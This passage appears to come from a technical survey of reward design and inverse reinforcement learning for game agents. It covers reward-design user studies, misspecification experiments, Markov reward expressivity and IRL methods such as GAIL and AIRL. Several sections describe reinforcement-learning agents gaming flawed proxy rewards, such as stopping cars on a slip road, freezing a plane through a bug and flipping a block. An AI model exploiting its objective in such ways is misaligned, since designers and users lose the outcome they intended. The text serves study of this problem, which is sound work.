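The ranking looks reasonable, since being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst. But the algorithm adds the rewards up over time, so the best policy under this table is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. If the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the agent has about a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. If it does, it earns roughly 2.7 on the way and perhaps 10 while eating, then loses about 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. That is a total of about 3.7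 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and the agent does far worse if it becomes thirsty before reaching the food. Staying at the water earns as much as 0.3 per step.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. But that person's own reward function gave +0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty, and it failed in this way when the food was far away.

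Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, in which a designer tunes a reward so closely to one learning set-up that it works badly in others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy placements, 15 (68%) had an earlier reward that clearly beat the final one when the researchers trained agents on both with a standard algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that gave 138,092 well-fed steps over all of training and submitted one that gave 1,031. This definition of overfitting is fairly broad, because losing under any one of three algorithms was enough, and the participant might have been using a different algorithm or different settings.

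The researchers' own computations are stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, then changed one setting of the algorithm and trained again. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the correlation between the two rankings of the rewards was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank in the first run was almost useless for predicting its rank in the second. In a smaller test with 107 rewards that the participants had written, one reward gave 232,055 well-fed steps with the algorithm DDQN and only 107 with A2C. A designer who chooses a reward by watching agents train is therefore fitting it to the algorithm as well as the task. This also makes published comparisons of algorithms less reliable, because the reward may have suited one of them better.

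The study is weaker evidence against hand-written rewards than it appears from its percentages. Participants could have written a correct reward by typing four numbers, so their failures came largely from bad habits, which training might cure. On the other hand, they knew the exact metric, and the grid had at most 36 squares. Designers of larger games usually can't compute the best policy under their reward, so they would discover that it was to stand and drink only after an agent had learned to do so.

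### Why a stronger agent can do worse

A weak agent may behave well under a flawed reward because it never finds the flaw. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents find it. They designed nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured their performance on a separate "true" reward. To vary the agents' ability, they mostly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

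For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly at a particular network size because the larger agents had switched strategies. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road for good. This left the passengers in those cars stuck, but it kept the average speed high because most cars were on the motorway and could keep moving fast.

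The results were mixed for Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane along a river and scores by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. The researchers rewarded one set of agents for a "pacifist run", in which the plane stays alive as long as possible and shoots as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less, but they also survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose despite the flawed proxy. Some agents, however, earned a high pacifist reward by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. In another Riverraid task, the true reward was for surviving while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Network size made no difference to the outcome, but the true reward rose at first and then declined as training on the proxy continued.

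In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation across the agents' own play, but agents still exploited the difference. A designer who finds that a proxy agrees well with the true reward in some sample games has therefore tested it only on that kind of play, and training may lead the agent to play differently.

The researchers made all nine rewards flawed on purpose, so the count of five out of nine doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the "true" rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, so the "misaligned" agent gave safer but more expensive care. The traffic result is more convincing, since hardly anyone would defend what happened to the cars on the slip road.

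Krakovna and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a collection of around 60 cases in which agents satisfied their stated objective without doing what the designers intended. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. They argue that specifying a task correctly can become more important as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. They also point out that a search for unexpected solutions produced AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 against Lee Sedol, so designers can't simply train agents to avoid surprises. Rewards that an algorithm learns from human judgements also have loopholes.

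A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that a proxy can ever be completely safe. A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy increases the return under one and reduces it under the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and therefore ranks all policies equally. This shows that hacking is possible, but training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. The paper also shows that useful unhackable pairs exist for limited sets of policies.

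### Play that has no score

In the examples so far, someone could state the goal, such as finishing the race or eating often. Game studios also want agents for jobs with no such goal. One is playtesting, in which people play an unfinished game to find its faults. Good playtesting needs many kinds of player, including some who wander about and some who pick fights, so a single agent with the highest possible score is a poor substitute.

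One approach is to write a separate reward for each style of play. *RIDGE* (Mohammed Shifan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) did this for Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft. The Explorer earned reward for seeing new ground, the Survivor for staying healthy and fed, the Craftsman for making tools and the Warrior for fighting. Each agent then kept to its style whatever the circumstances. An Explorer with a fixed reward keeps exploring while it starves, whereas a human player would stop to eat and then go back to exploring.

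RIDGE trains one agent on all four rewards and changes their weights during play. The weight on survival rises when health, food, drink or energy runs low, and the weight on fighting rises when enemies are near. A sudden change of reward can upset the learning algorithm, so the weights shift gradually and the network keeps a separate estimate of future return for each of the four styles. The researchers compared how often the agents made a wooden pickaxe and a wooden sword:

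| Agent | Made a pickaxe | Made a sword |
|---|---|---|
| Craftsman | 70% | 16% |
| Warrior | 12% | 79% |
| RIDGE | 32% | 26% |

RIDGE was the only agent to make both tools fairly often, but it was much worse than each specialist at that specialist's own job. When the researchers gave the four rewards fixed equal weights instead, the overall score was roughly 30–50% lower, so the changing weights helped. They trained only three agents per condition, in a single game, and the percentages do not show how often RIDGE made both tools in the same episode. RIDGE's designers also had to write four rewards and a rule for mixing them. A coded reward can produce some variety of style, but only styles that the designers thought of and could define by events in the game.

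Playtesters at Electronic Arts search the ice hockey game NHL 26 for exploits, which are ways of scoring that beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper far too easily. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search for them. Each agent controlled a single attacker against the goalkeeper, using the same buttons and sticks as a human player. It earned reward for goals, with extra rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking promising shots.

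The researchers first trained 20 agents independently from different random starting points. Nine learned to score with a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 with a backhand from the right. Both methods scored well, so the reward worked as intended, but it was the wrong reward for testers who wanted a list of weaknesses, because the algorithm kept finding the same two. They would have had to fix both before further training was likely to find a third.

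Rewriting the reward between runs solved much of this. After each agent finished training, the researchers recorded its usual type of shot and the average spot it scored from. Later agents got no reward for a goal with the same type of shot from within two metres of that spot. Ten such runs took 14 hours on one computer and found the two familiar methods plus eight more. When the researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, six of the methods matched exploits that human playtesters had already found in hours of play. In a longer series of 30 runs, 19 produced a method that scored at least 10% of the time, but only three of the last eleven did.

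The researchers did not expect some of the results. A few agents learned to get the puck into the net without shooting, which the software did not record at first because it logged only shots. One agent used two shooting positions, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the excluded circle, so the next agents could still earn reward for the same shots. People also had to decide which methods were exploits and which were good hockey. Fuchs and colleagues remark that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. This also limits demonstrations, because a tester cannot demonstrate an undiscovered exploit. For finding new exploits, a hand-written reward with a simple rule for excluding earlier solutions may well be the better tool.

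A studio that wants a house in Minecraft to look attractive cannot score it by counting goals, as it could in a sports game. The BASALT competition used building tasks of this sort because they are so hard to score in code.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

For some tasks, even a very clever designer could not find a suitable Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that three kinds of task all include such cases. In the first kind, the task is a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must give all of them a higher return than every other policy. In the other two, the task is a ranking of policies or a ranking of recorded episodes.

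In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer accepts any policy that presses a different colour in each room. A Markov reward assigns one number to each button in each room, R₁ and B₁ in the first and R₂ and B₂ in the second. The acceptable policies earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂, while the unacceptable ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. Each pair adds up to R₁ + B₁ + R₂ + B₂, so the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

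In a summary of the same work on DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a more game-like example, in which an agent must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If the state records only the agent's position, the reward for a clockwise move cannot depend on which way the agent was already going, so it cannot rule out turning back.

The designer can fix this by adding the colour that the agent pressed in the first room to the state in the second, then giving +1 for pressing the other colour. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make this reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They start from a person's preferences between possible histories of play. These preferences must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They must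 also satisfy a new axiom about time, under which putting the same step in front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by some factor but may not reverse it. That factor acts as the discount for the step. The two-room task breaks the new axiom because pressing red first makes blue the better second choice, while pressing blue first makes red better.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples involves a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start because the two policies produce the same play. This seems right for games, where designers care about what happens on the screen.

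A designer might want a racing agent to be as fast as possible while averaging no more than one collision per race. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals, which maximise one quantity while limiting the average of another, can also violate two of the standard axioms. When they do, no Markov reward ranks policies as the designer would.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting rewards could express only a fraction of them. But these tasks were random sets of policies, which may not resemble the tasks people care about. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and writing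 that list is the hard part for someone who wants an agent that plays Catcher like a cautious beginner.

### How much better design can repair

Defenders of hand-written rewards can fairly argue that many of these failures are fixable. The boat needed a better reward for racing, and most of the 30 participants needed a reminder that rewards accumulate over time. Booth and colleagues suggest that designers write one reward that states the task faithfully, for evaluation, and another that they can tune to the algorithm, for training. An agent could still exploit the training reward, but designers would see the damage when they evaluated it. They also recommend tools that show designers how much each part of a reward contributes to the agent's behaviour.

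Roy proposes using constraints instead of penalty terms for requirements such as a limit on collisions. The designer states how often an event may happen, and the training algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty until the agent stays within that limit. Designers then don't have to guess the size of the penalty, which they find hard. The method still requires code that recognises the event, which is easy to write for a collision and difficult for an unsporting manoeuvre.

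Designers can also check how good a reward is before they train anything on it. Muslimani and colleagues developed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely the reward's ranking of several samples of behaviour matches a person's preferences among them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it with people designing rewards for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Participants who used the coefficient produced rewards that led to more successful agents, and they rated the mental workload 30% lower than without it.

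They still revised their designs 40 times for a game where the goal is to land safely between two flags. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead designers if people's stated preferences do not match what they really want. A designer who uses it has to collect human judgements of behaviour as well as write the code.

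## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and why the answer is not unique

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a recording of play and infers a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also described the main obstacle, that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the algorithm picks the wrong one, an agent trained on it may behave well only until something in the game changes.

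### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

Copying the demonstrator's key presses is more direct than inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the usual reason for inferring the reward anyway. They write that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their example is motorway driving. A recording of one drive can't be reused as a script because the traffic is different each time, but the driver's priorities, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the right-hand lane, might be expressed as a dozen numbers that still apply in new traffic. Abbeel and Ng could drive well but did not believe they could write those numbers down with confidence.

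In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace a similar argument to economics. A pattern in people's past behaviour may stop holding when a government changes its policy, so a forecaster needs to know what people were trying to achieve.

Abbeel and Ng tested the idea on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where the reward depended only on which of 64 regions the agent was in. A program that copied the expert's action in squares where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more recordings than the program that inferred a reward. The test favoured inference, though, because the researchers gave that program the regions, so it had only 64 numbers to learn, while the copying program had to learn what to do in more than 16,000 squares.

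### Five styles of driving

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state that the designer has chosen, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane, and w is the list of unknown weights. Every policy π then has a list of expected feature totals,

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

and its expected return is w · μ(π). If an agent's totals match the demonstrator's, it earns the same return whatever the weights are. Suppose both have a total of 8 for the right-hand lane and 0.5 for collisions. With weights of 1 and −5 they both earn 5.5, and with weights of 0.5 and −1 they both earn 3.5.

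The algorithm starts with one arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny lead. The designer can then inspect the policies and pick one, or have the agent choose one at random before each episode, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the demonstrator's.

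To try this out, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible. These are the results for collisions in four of the styles, on a scale where 1 would mean a collision at every moment:

| Style | Driver | Agent | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
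| Drive off the road on the right, swerving back to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

The last two drivers hit cars equally often, but the inferred weight on collisions is more than ten times larger for the driver who hit them on purpose. The other driver hit cars because of staying in the middle lane, and a large weight on that lane explains those collisions.

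Two minutes of driving was enough to demonstrate a style, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to specify one this way. But the researchers chose the features, picked each final policy by inspection and judged the likeness by watching. If their features had included nothing about hesitation, the method could not have learned to hesitate. Their proof also gives a formula for how much data is enough, and it requires far more than they used. With 15 features, coming within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% confidence would take about 19,000 recordings, and they used one per style. The formula covers the worst case, so smaller amounts may often work.

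Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the agent's performance, but not whether the inferred weights are correct. Tucker and colleagues point out that an agent that matched the demonstrator perfectly may therefore do arbitrarily badly if the environment starts to respond differently to its actions.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A player who wants to catch the fruit in Catcher will sometimes press the wrong key. If the algorithm assumes that every press was the best one available, it has to find a reward that makes the slips look sensible. Many methods assume instead that the demonstrator is noisily rational, and chooses action a in state s with probability

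π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the return that the demonstrator can expect from taking action a and then playing as well as possible. The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the mistakes disappear.

Suppose pressing left is worth 1 more than pressing right. The model then gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β)) for pressing left, which is 52% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. Now suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that left is better by 1 or that right is. After seeing the player press left once, the observer should believe that left is better with the same probability as the model gives for that press. A single choice therefore reveals more about the reward when the player is more careful, which corresponds to a higher β. At β = 1, a second press of the left key would raise the observer's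 confidence from 73% to 88%.

The observer has to assume or estimate β. If someone presses left seven times out of ten, then under the model β times the difference in value is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The difference could be 0.85 with β = 1 or 0.17 with β = 5. A wrong β can also mislead the observer. If the observer assumes β = 5 but the player's true β is 1, the player presses the worse key 27% of the time, and one such press would leave the observer 99.3% sure of the wrong answer.

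In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the same idea to whole routes instead of single actions. Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't determine a single mixture of behaviour, because many mixtures can have the same feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the totals allow. In an environment without chance events, the probability of a route is then proportional to exp(θ · f), where f lists the feature totals along the route and θ lists the reward weights. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators used more than the model predicts and lowers the weight of any they used less.

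The two models can give different probabilities. Suppose two roads leave a town and one of them later forks, so there are three equally good routes to the destination. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability equally at the first junction and again at the fork, so the route without a fork gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

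Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type and the number of left turns. They then predicted the drivers' routes on 7,403 other trips. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the real one on 53% of the trips, compared with 51% for the best version of the action-by-action model and 43% for predicting the fastest route. Inferring the drivers' priorities noticeably improved the predictions, but the choice between the two models of noise made little difference.

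### One walk and four rewards

A very small game shows how different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Four squares stand in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The player starts on square 1, can press left or right, and finishes on reaching square 4. Pressing towards a wall leaves the player where they are. The discount factor is 0.9, and the recording shows a player pressing right three times. Here are four rewards under which no other behaviour does better:

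- zero for everything
- a goal reward of 1 for reaching square 4
- the goal reward plus a place bonus, which is a potential-based bonus with potentials of 0, 1 and 2 on the first three squares and 0 on the last
- the goal reward plus a key bonus of 1 for every press of right and −1 for every press of left

Now the designer bricks up the way from square 3 to square 4 and opens a door at the left end of the corridor. A player on square 1 who presses left goes through the door and straight to square 4. The four rewards no longer lead to the same behaviour:

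| Reward | Return from the recorded walk | Best behaviour in the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Anything at all |
| Goal | 0.81 | Press left and finish |
| Goal plus place bonus | 0.81 | Press left and finish |
| Goal plus key bonus | 3.52 | Press right for ever |

With the key bonus, walking up to the bricks and pushing against them earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Going through the door earns 1 for the goal and loses 1 for pressing left. The place bonus avoids this problem because potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged in any layout.

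Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour most clearly better than the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but among the rewards listed here it favours the one with the key bonus. On square 3, pressing right beats pressing left by 0.19 under the goal reward and by 0.48 with the key bonus, or by 0.24 if all the rewards in the key-bonus version are halved to give both versions the same maximum. Ng and Russell avoided this particular problem by considering only rewards that depend on the state. This excludes a reward for pressing keys, so the walk can be explained only by where it leads.

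An observer can also learn more about the reward from a noisy demonstrator than from a perfect one. Under the zero reward, the player would be equally likely to press either key on every square. Only one walk in eight would consist of three right presses, and the chance of twenty such walks in a row would be about one in a billion billion. The frequency of mistakes on each square also indicates how much reward a wrong press there loses. Under the goal reward, a wrong press loses the least on square 1, so a noisily rational player would make the most mistakes there. With the key bonus, a wrong press loses the most on square 1, so the player would make the fewest there. With enough recordings, an observer could distinguish these two rewards, provided they know β.

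### What more recordings can settle

Even unlimited recordings in one environment leave some ambiguity. Cao and colleagues studied a close relative of the noisily rational demonstrator, whose return includes a small bonus for keeping choices random. They assumed that the observer knows β and the exact probability of every action. They proved that for any function v, which assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that explains the behaviour and makes v(s) the return expected from state s:

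R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The observer sees the policy π but not the value function v, so any v is consistent with the recordings. The corridor has six unknown rewards, one for each combination of three squares and two keys. The recordings show how often the player presses right on each square, which gives three independent facts and leaves three unknowns.

If v is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to (1/β) log π(a|s), which is highest for the keys the demonstrator pressed most often. An agent that is noisy in the same way, trained on this reward, would keep pressing those keys with the same frequencies no matter where the designer put the walls. Like the +1 for doing what the cautious beginner would have done, this reward fits the recordings perfectly but has none of the advantages that made inferring a reward seem better than copying the demonstrator.

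Recordings from two different situations can help, because they separate what a player gains now from what the player expects later. Suppose one key gives x points at once, another gives y points a step later, and β = 1. A player with a discount factor of 0.5 presses both keys equally often, which shows only that x = 0.5y. A more patient player, with a discount factor of 0.9, presses the first key 40% of the time, so x − 0.9y = log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. Solving the two equations gives y ≈ 1 and x ≈ 0.5. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that recordings under two discount factors, or in two environments that respond differently enough to the player's actions, determine the reward up to an added constant.

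Demonstrations from a single environment can be enough to identify the reward if every episode has the same known length, the reward rule stays the same and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Only the immediate reward matters on the last step, so changes in behaviour as time runs out show how much the player was thinking ahead.

Game designers can use these results more easily than most, because building a second level is much easier than arranging a second economy, as an economist would have to do. But the player must want the same thing in both levels, and the observer must still know β. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the reward.

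The remaining ambiguity may not matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same, and which leave the best policy the same. For a noisily rational demonstrator, every reward that fits unlimited data leads to the same best policies in that environment, so an agent that will play the same game can use any of them. A flawless demonstrator reveals less, because the recordings contain little information about states the demonstrator never visits. For example, an expert at Catcher who always gets under the fruit early never shows what to do when the fruit is about to land on the other side of the screen.

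Skalse and colleagues' result about new environments is much less reassuring. On an icy square, pressing right might move the player forward half the time and otherwise do nothing. A reward of 1 for either outcome then has the same average as a reward of 2 for moving and 0 for staying, or 0 for moving and 2 for staying. No amount of play on the ice would reveal which of the three is correct. If the ice melts and every press succeeds, the same press earns 1, 2 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's effects have changed, the inferred reward for that action could have any average value.

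The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this kind of ambiguity disappears, but the kind Cao and colleagues described remains. The proof also concerns what the data can guarantee, not what a sensible algorithm will choose. Ziebart and colleagues gave every road of the same type and speed the same features, and learned one set of weights from trips to many destinations. Their model therefore could not reward a turn at a particular junction just because the taxi drivers often made it. A designer who restricts the reward in similar ways may get one that transfers well, but the taxi test does not show how well, since all the trips were in the same city.

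### Telling preferences from mistakes

Building more levels does not help if the observer is wrong about how the player turns preferences into actions. Suppose a beginner misses one fruit in five. The beginner may want to catch every fruit but react too slowly, may want to miss exactly the ones they missed, or may want to miss them all but usually fail. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a demonstrator as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner.

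Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. One very simple explanation has a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Another has a reward of zero and a planner that produces the demonstrator's behaviour regardless of the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these two are barely longer than a description of it. An account of what the beginner wants and how beginners go wrong is likely to be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few extra symbols. The explanation that a player likes catching fruit and is fairly good at it is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the player hates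 catching fruit and systematically does the opposite of what they want.

The lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict their argument to "reasonable" languages, which they can't define. This weakens the formal claim more than the practical one, since a designer would have to rig the language to make the sensible explanation the shortest. A better objection is that nobody has to infer preferences without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and agree that current methods can work well on many well-specified problems. They argue that the method needs some assumption about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't provide. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

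In Catcher, assuming that players would rather catch the fruit than miss it rules out the perverse explanations, but the meaning of a particular habit is harder to determine. Suppose a beginner overshoots the fruit on seven approaches out of ten because of slow reactions. The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random, so it cannot attribute a regular mistake to slowness. At β = 1, it infers that overshooting is worth 0.85 more than stopping in the right place. Researchers have built models that infer a specific bias, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences, but these models can detect only the biases their designers included. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or noisily rational, and their theorems do not cover demonstrators who are neither.

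Data also cannot determine how the algorithm should treat the cautious beginner's misses, because that depends on what the designer wants. The algorithm should treat them as mistakes and leave them out of the reward if the designer wants an agent that catches fruit, but they are part of the behaviour to learn if the agent is meant to play like a beginner. An agent trained to maximise a reward that leaves them out would stop missing. Adding random noise to its choices would bring some misses back, but they would differ from a beginner's, which come from reacting late and correcting too far.

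### People who mean to teach

The models so far assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task, but someone who knows that a learner is watching may behave differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who considers what an observer would conclude from each possible demonstration j. When the true reward is R, the teacher chooses j with probability proportional to P(R|j)^α, where P(R|j) is the observer's confidence in R after seeing j and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstrations.

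Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal, but one starts towards a second possible goal. A person simply walking to the first goal would take each route half the time, while a person heading for the second would always take the shared route. An observer who sees someone set off along the shared route would give the first goal a probability of one third, but would be certain of the first goal if the person took the other route. With α = 1, a teacher demonstrating the first goal picks the clearer route 75% of the time.

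Ho and colleagues tested 59 people on a grid with three possible goals. They promised some participants a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often participants approached from the side that made their aim clearest. The second group, who were teaching, did so on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

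In a second experiment, with 58 people, some colours of tile were safe to walk on and stepping on others lost points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching went out of their way to step on safe coloured tiles and sometimes walked back and forth between them. The teachers revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true reward more accurately from the teachers' recordings than from the others', even though it was not designed for demonstrators who were trying to teach.

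This suggests that telling people someone will learn from their recordings could make a few recordings more useful. But teaching was easy in this experiment, because players lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles, and the two groups scored about the same. In Catcher, a player who moved the paddle back and forth to demonstrate something would miss fruit. The researchers also barred the algorithm from giving any tile except the goal a positive weight. Without that restriction, it could have inferred from the pacing that people enjoy standing on coloured tiles. Teaching could distort a recording of style even more, since a person asked to demonstrate caution may well exaggerate it, and an agent trained on the recording would learn the exaggeration.

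## Learning rewards from demonstrations in video games

The early methods for inferring a reward relied on information that a video game does not normally provide. Abbeel and Ng chose a short list of features, such as lanes and collisions, and Ziebart and colleagues had a map showing where each road led. An agent that plays from the screen has only pixels, and it has to press a key to learn how the game responds. By 2017, researchers had methods for simulated robotics that could infer a reward without knowing in advance how actions affect the environment. Tucker and colleagues tried to apply these methods to video games and ran into three further difficulties.

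One difficulty was the size of the input. An Atari state has 28,224 numbers, while a simulated humanoid, one of the harder robotics tasks, has 376. Another was that rewards in games often change abruptly. A robot's reward typically changes smoothly with its speed or its distance from a target, so a near miss earns almost as much as a hit. In a shooting game, a shot that misses the target by one pixel earns nothing.

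The third difficulty was that good players may handle the same situation in different ways. Suppose an expert sometimes swerves left around an obstacle and sometimes swerves right. An algorithm that learns from both choices in nearly identical states may give both directions a similar reward. An agent trained on that reward might go a little way in each direction and hit the obstacle. Preventing this requires a reward that changes sharply between positions slightly left and slightly right of the obstacle, which is harder for a neural network to represent.

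### Training against a discriminator

Abbeel and Ng's method, like many older ones, needs a full round of reinforcement learning each time it adjusts the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need for this, since the aim is usually a policy and the reward is only a means to it.

A player's occupancy measure records how often the player is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. "Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" shows that if the algorithm may choose any reward at all, inferring one from demonstrations by the maximum entropy method and then training on it gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. An algorithm can therefore skip inferring the reward and try to match the occupancy measure directly.

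An exact match is a bad target when there are only a few recordings, because the agent would have to avoid every combination of state and action that they happen to leave out. Ho and Ermon instead used a discriminator, a neural network that looks at a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that they came from the learner and not the expert. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner plays under its current policy.
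2. The algorithm trains the discriminator to tell the learner's play from the recordings.
3. The algorithm updates the learner's policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward.

An action that the discriminator attributes to the learner, with D = 0.9, earns a reward of about 0.1, while one that it attributes to the expert, with D = 0.1, earns about 2.3. As the learner's play becomes more like the expert's, the discriminator distinguishes them less reliably, and at a perfect match it outputs 0.5 for every action. Researchers had already trained two networks against each other in this way to generate realistic images.

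Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, it almost always reached at least 0.7 on the harder simulated-robot tasks. On the humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried, whereas behavioural cloning never got above 0.6. Cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. The adversarial method reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it took about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. This is a reasonable trade in a game that takes little computing power to run.

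### Getting a reward out of the discriminator

The discriminator is useless as a reward once training has succeeded, because a new agent would earn the same for every action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by giving the discriminator a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here D is the probability that the action came from the expert, the reverse of the convention above. The learner's probability of taking the action, π(a|s), is already known, so only the function f in D needs training. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

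Suppose that in some state the expert presses left 60% of the time and the learner only 20%, that both otherwise press right, and that both reach the state equally often. The best discriminator gives left a value of D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so exp(f) must be 0.6. The learner then earns log 3, or about 1.1, for pressing left and log 0.5, or about −0.7, for pressing right, so training makes it press left more often. When it reaches 60%, both rewards are zero and D is 0.5. But f is still log 0.6 for left and log 0.4 for right, so it can be used as a reward for another agent.

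In general, f converges to the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. For a noisily rational expert, this equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the expert's overall prospects in that state. The advantage is also one of the ambiguous rewards Cao and colleagues described, specifically the one that rewards pressing the expert's usual keys regardless of where the walls are.

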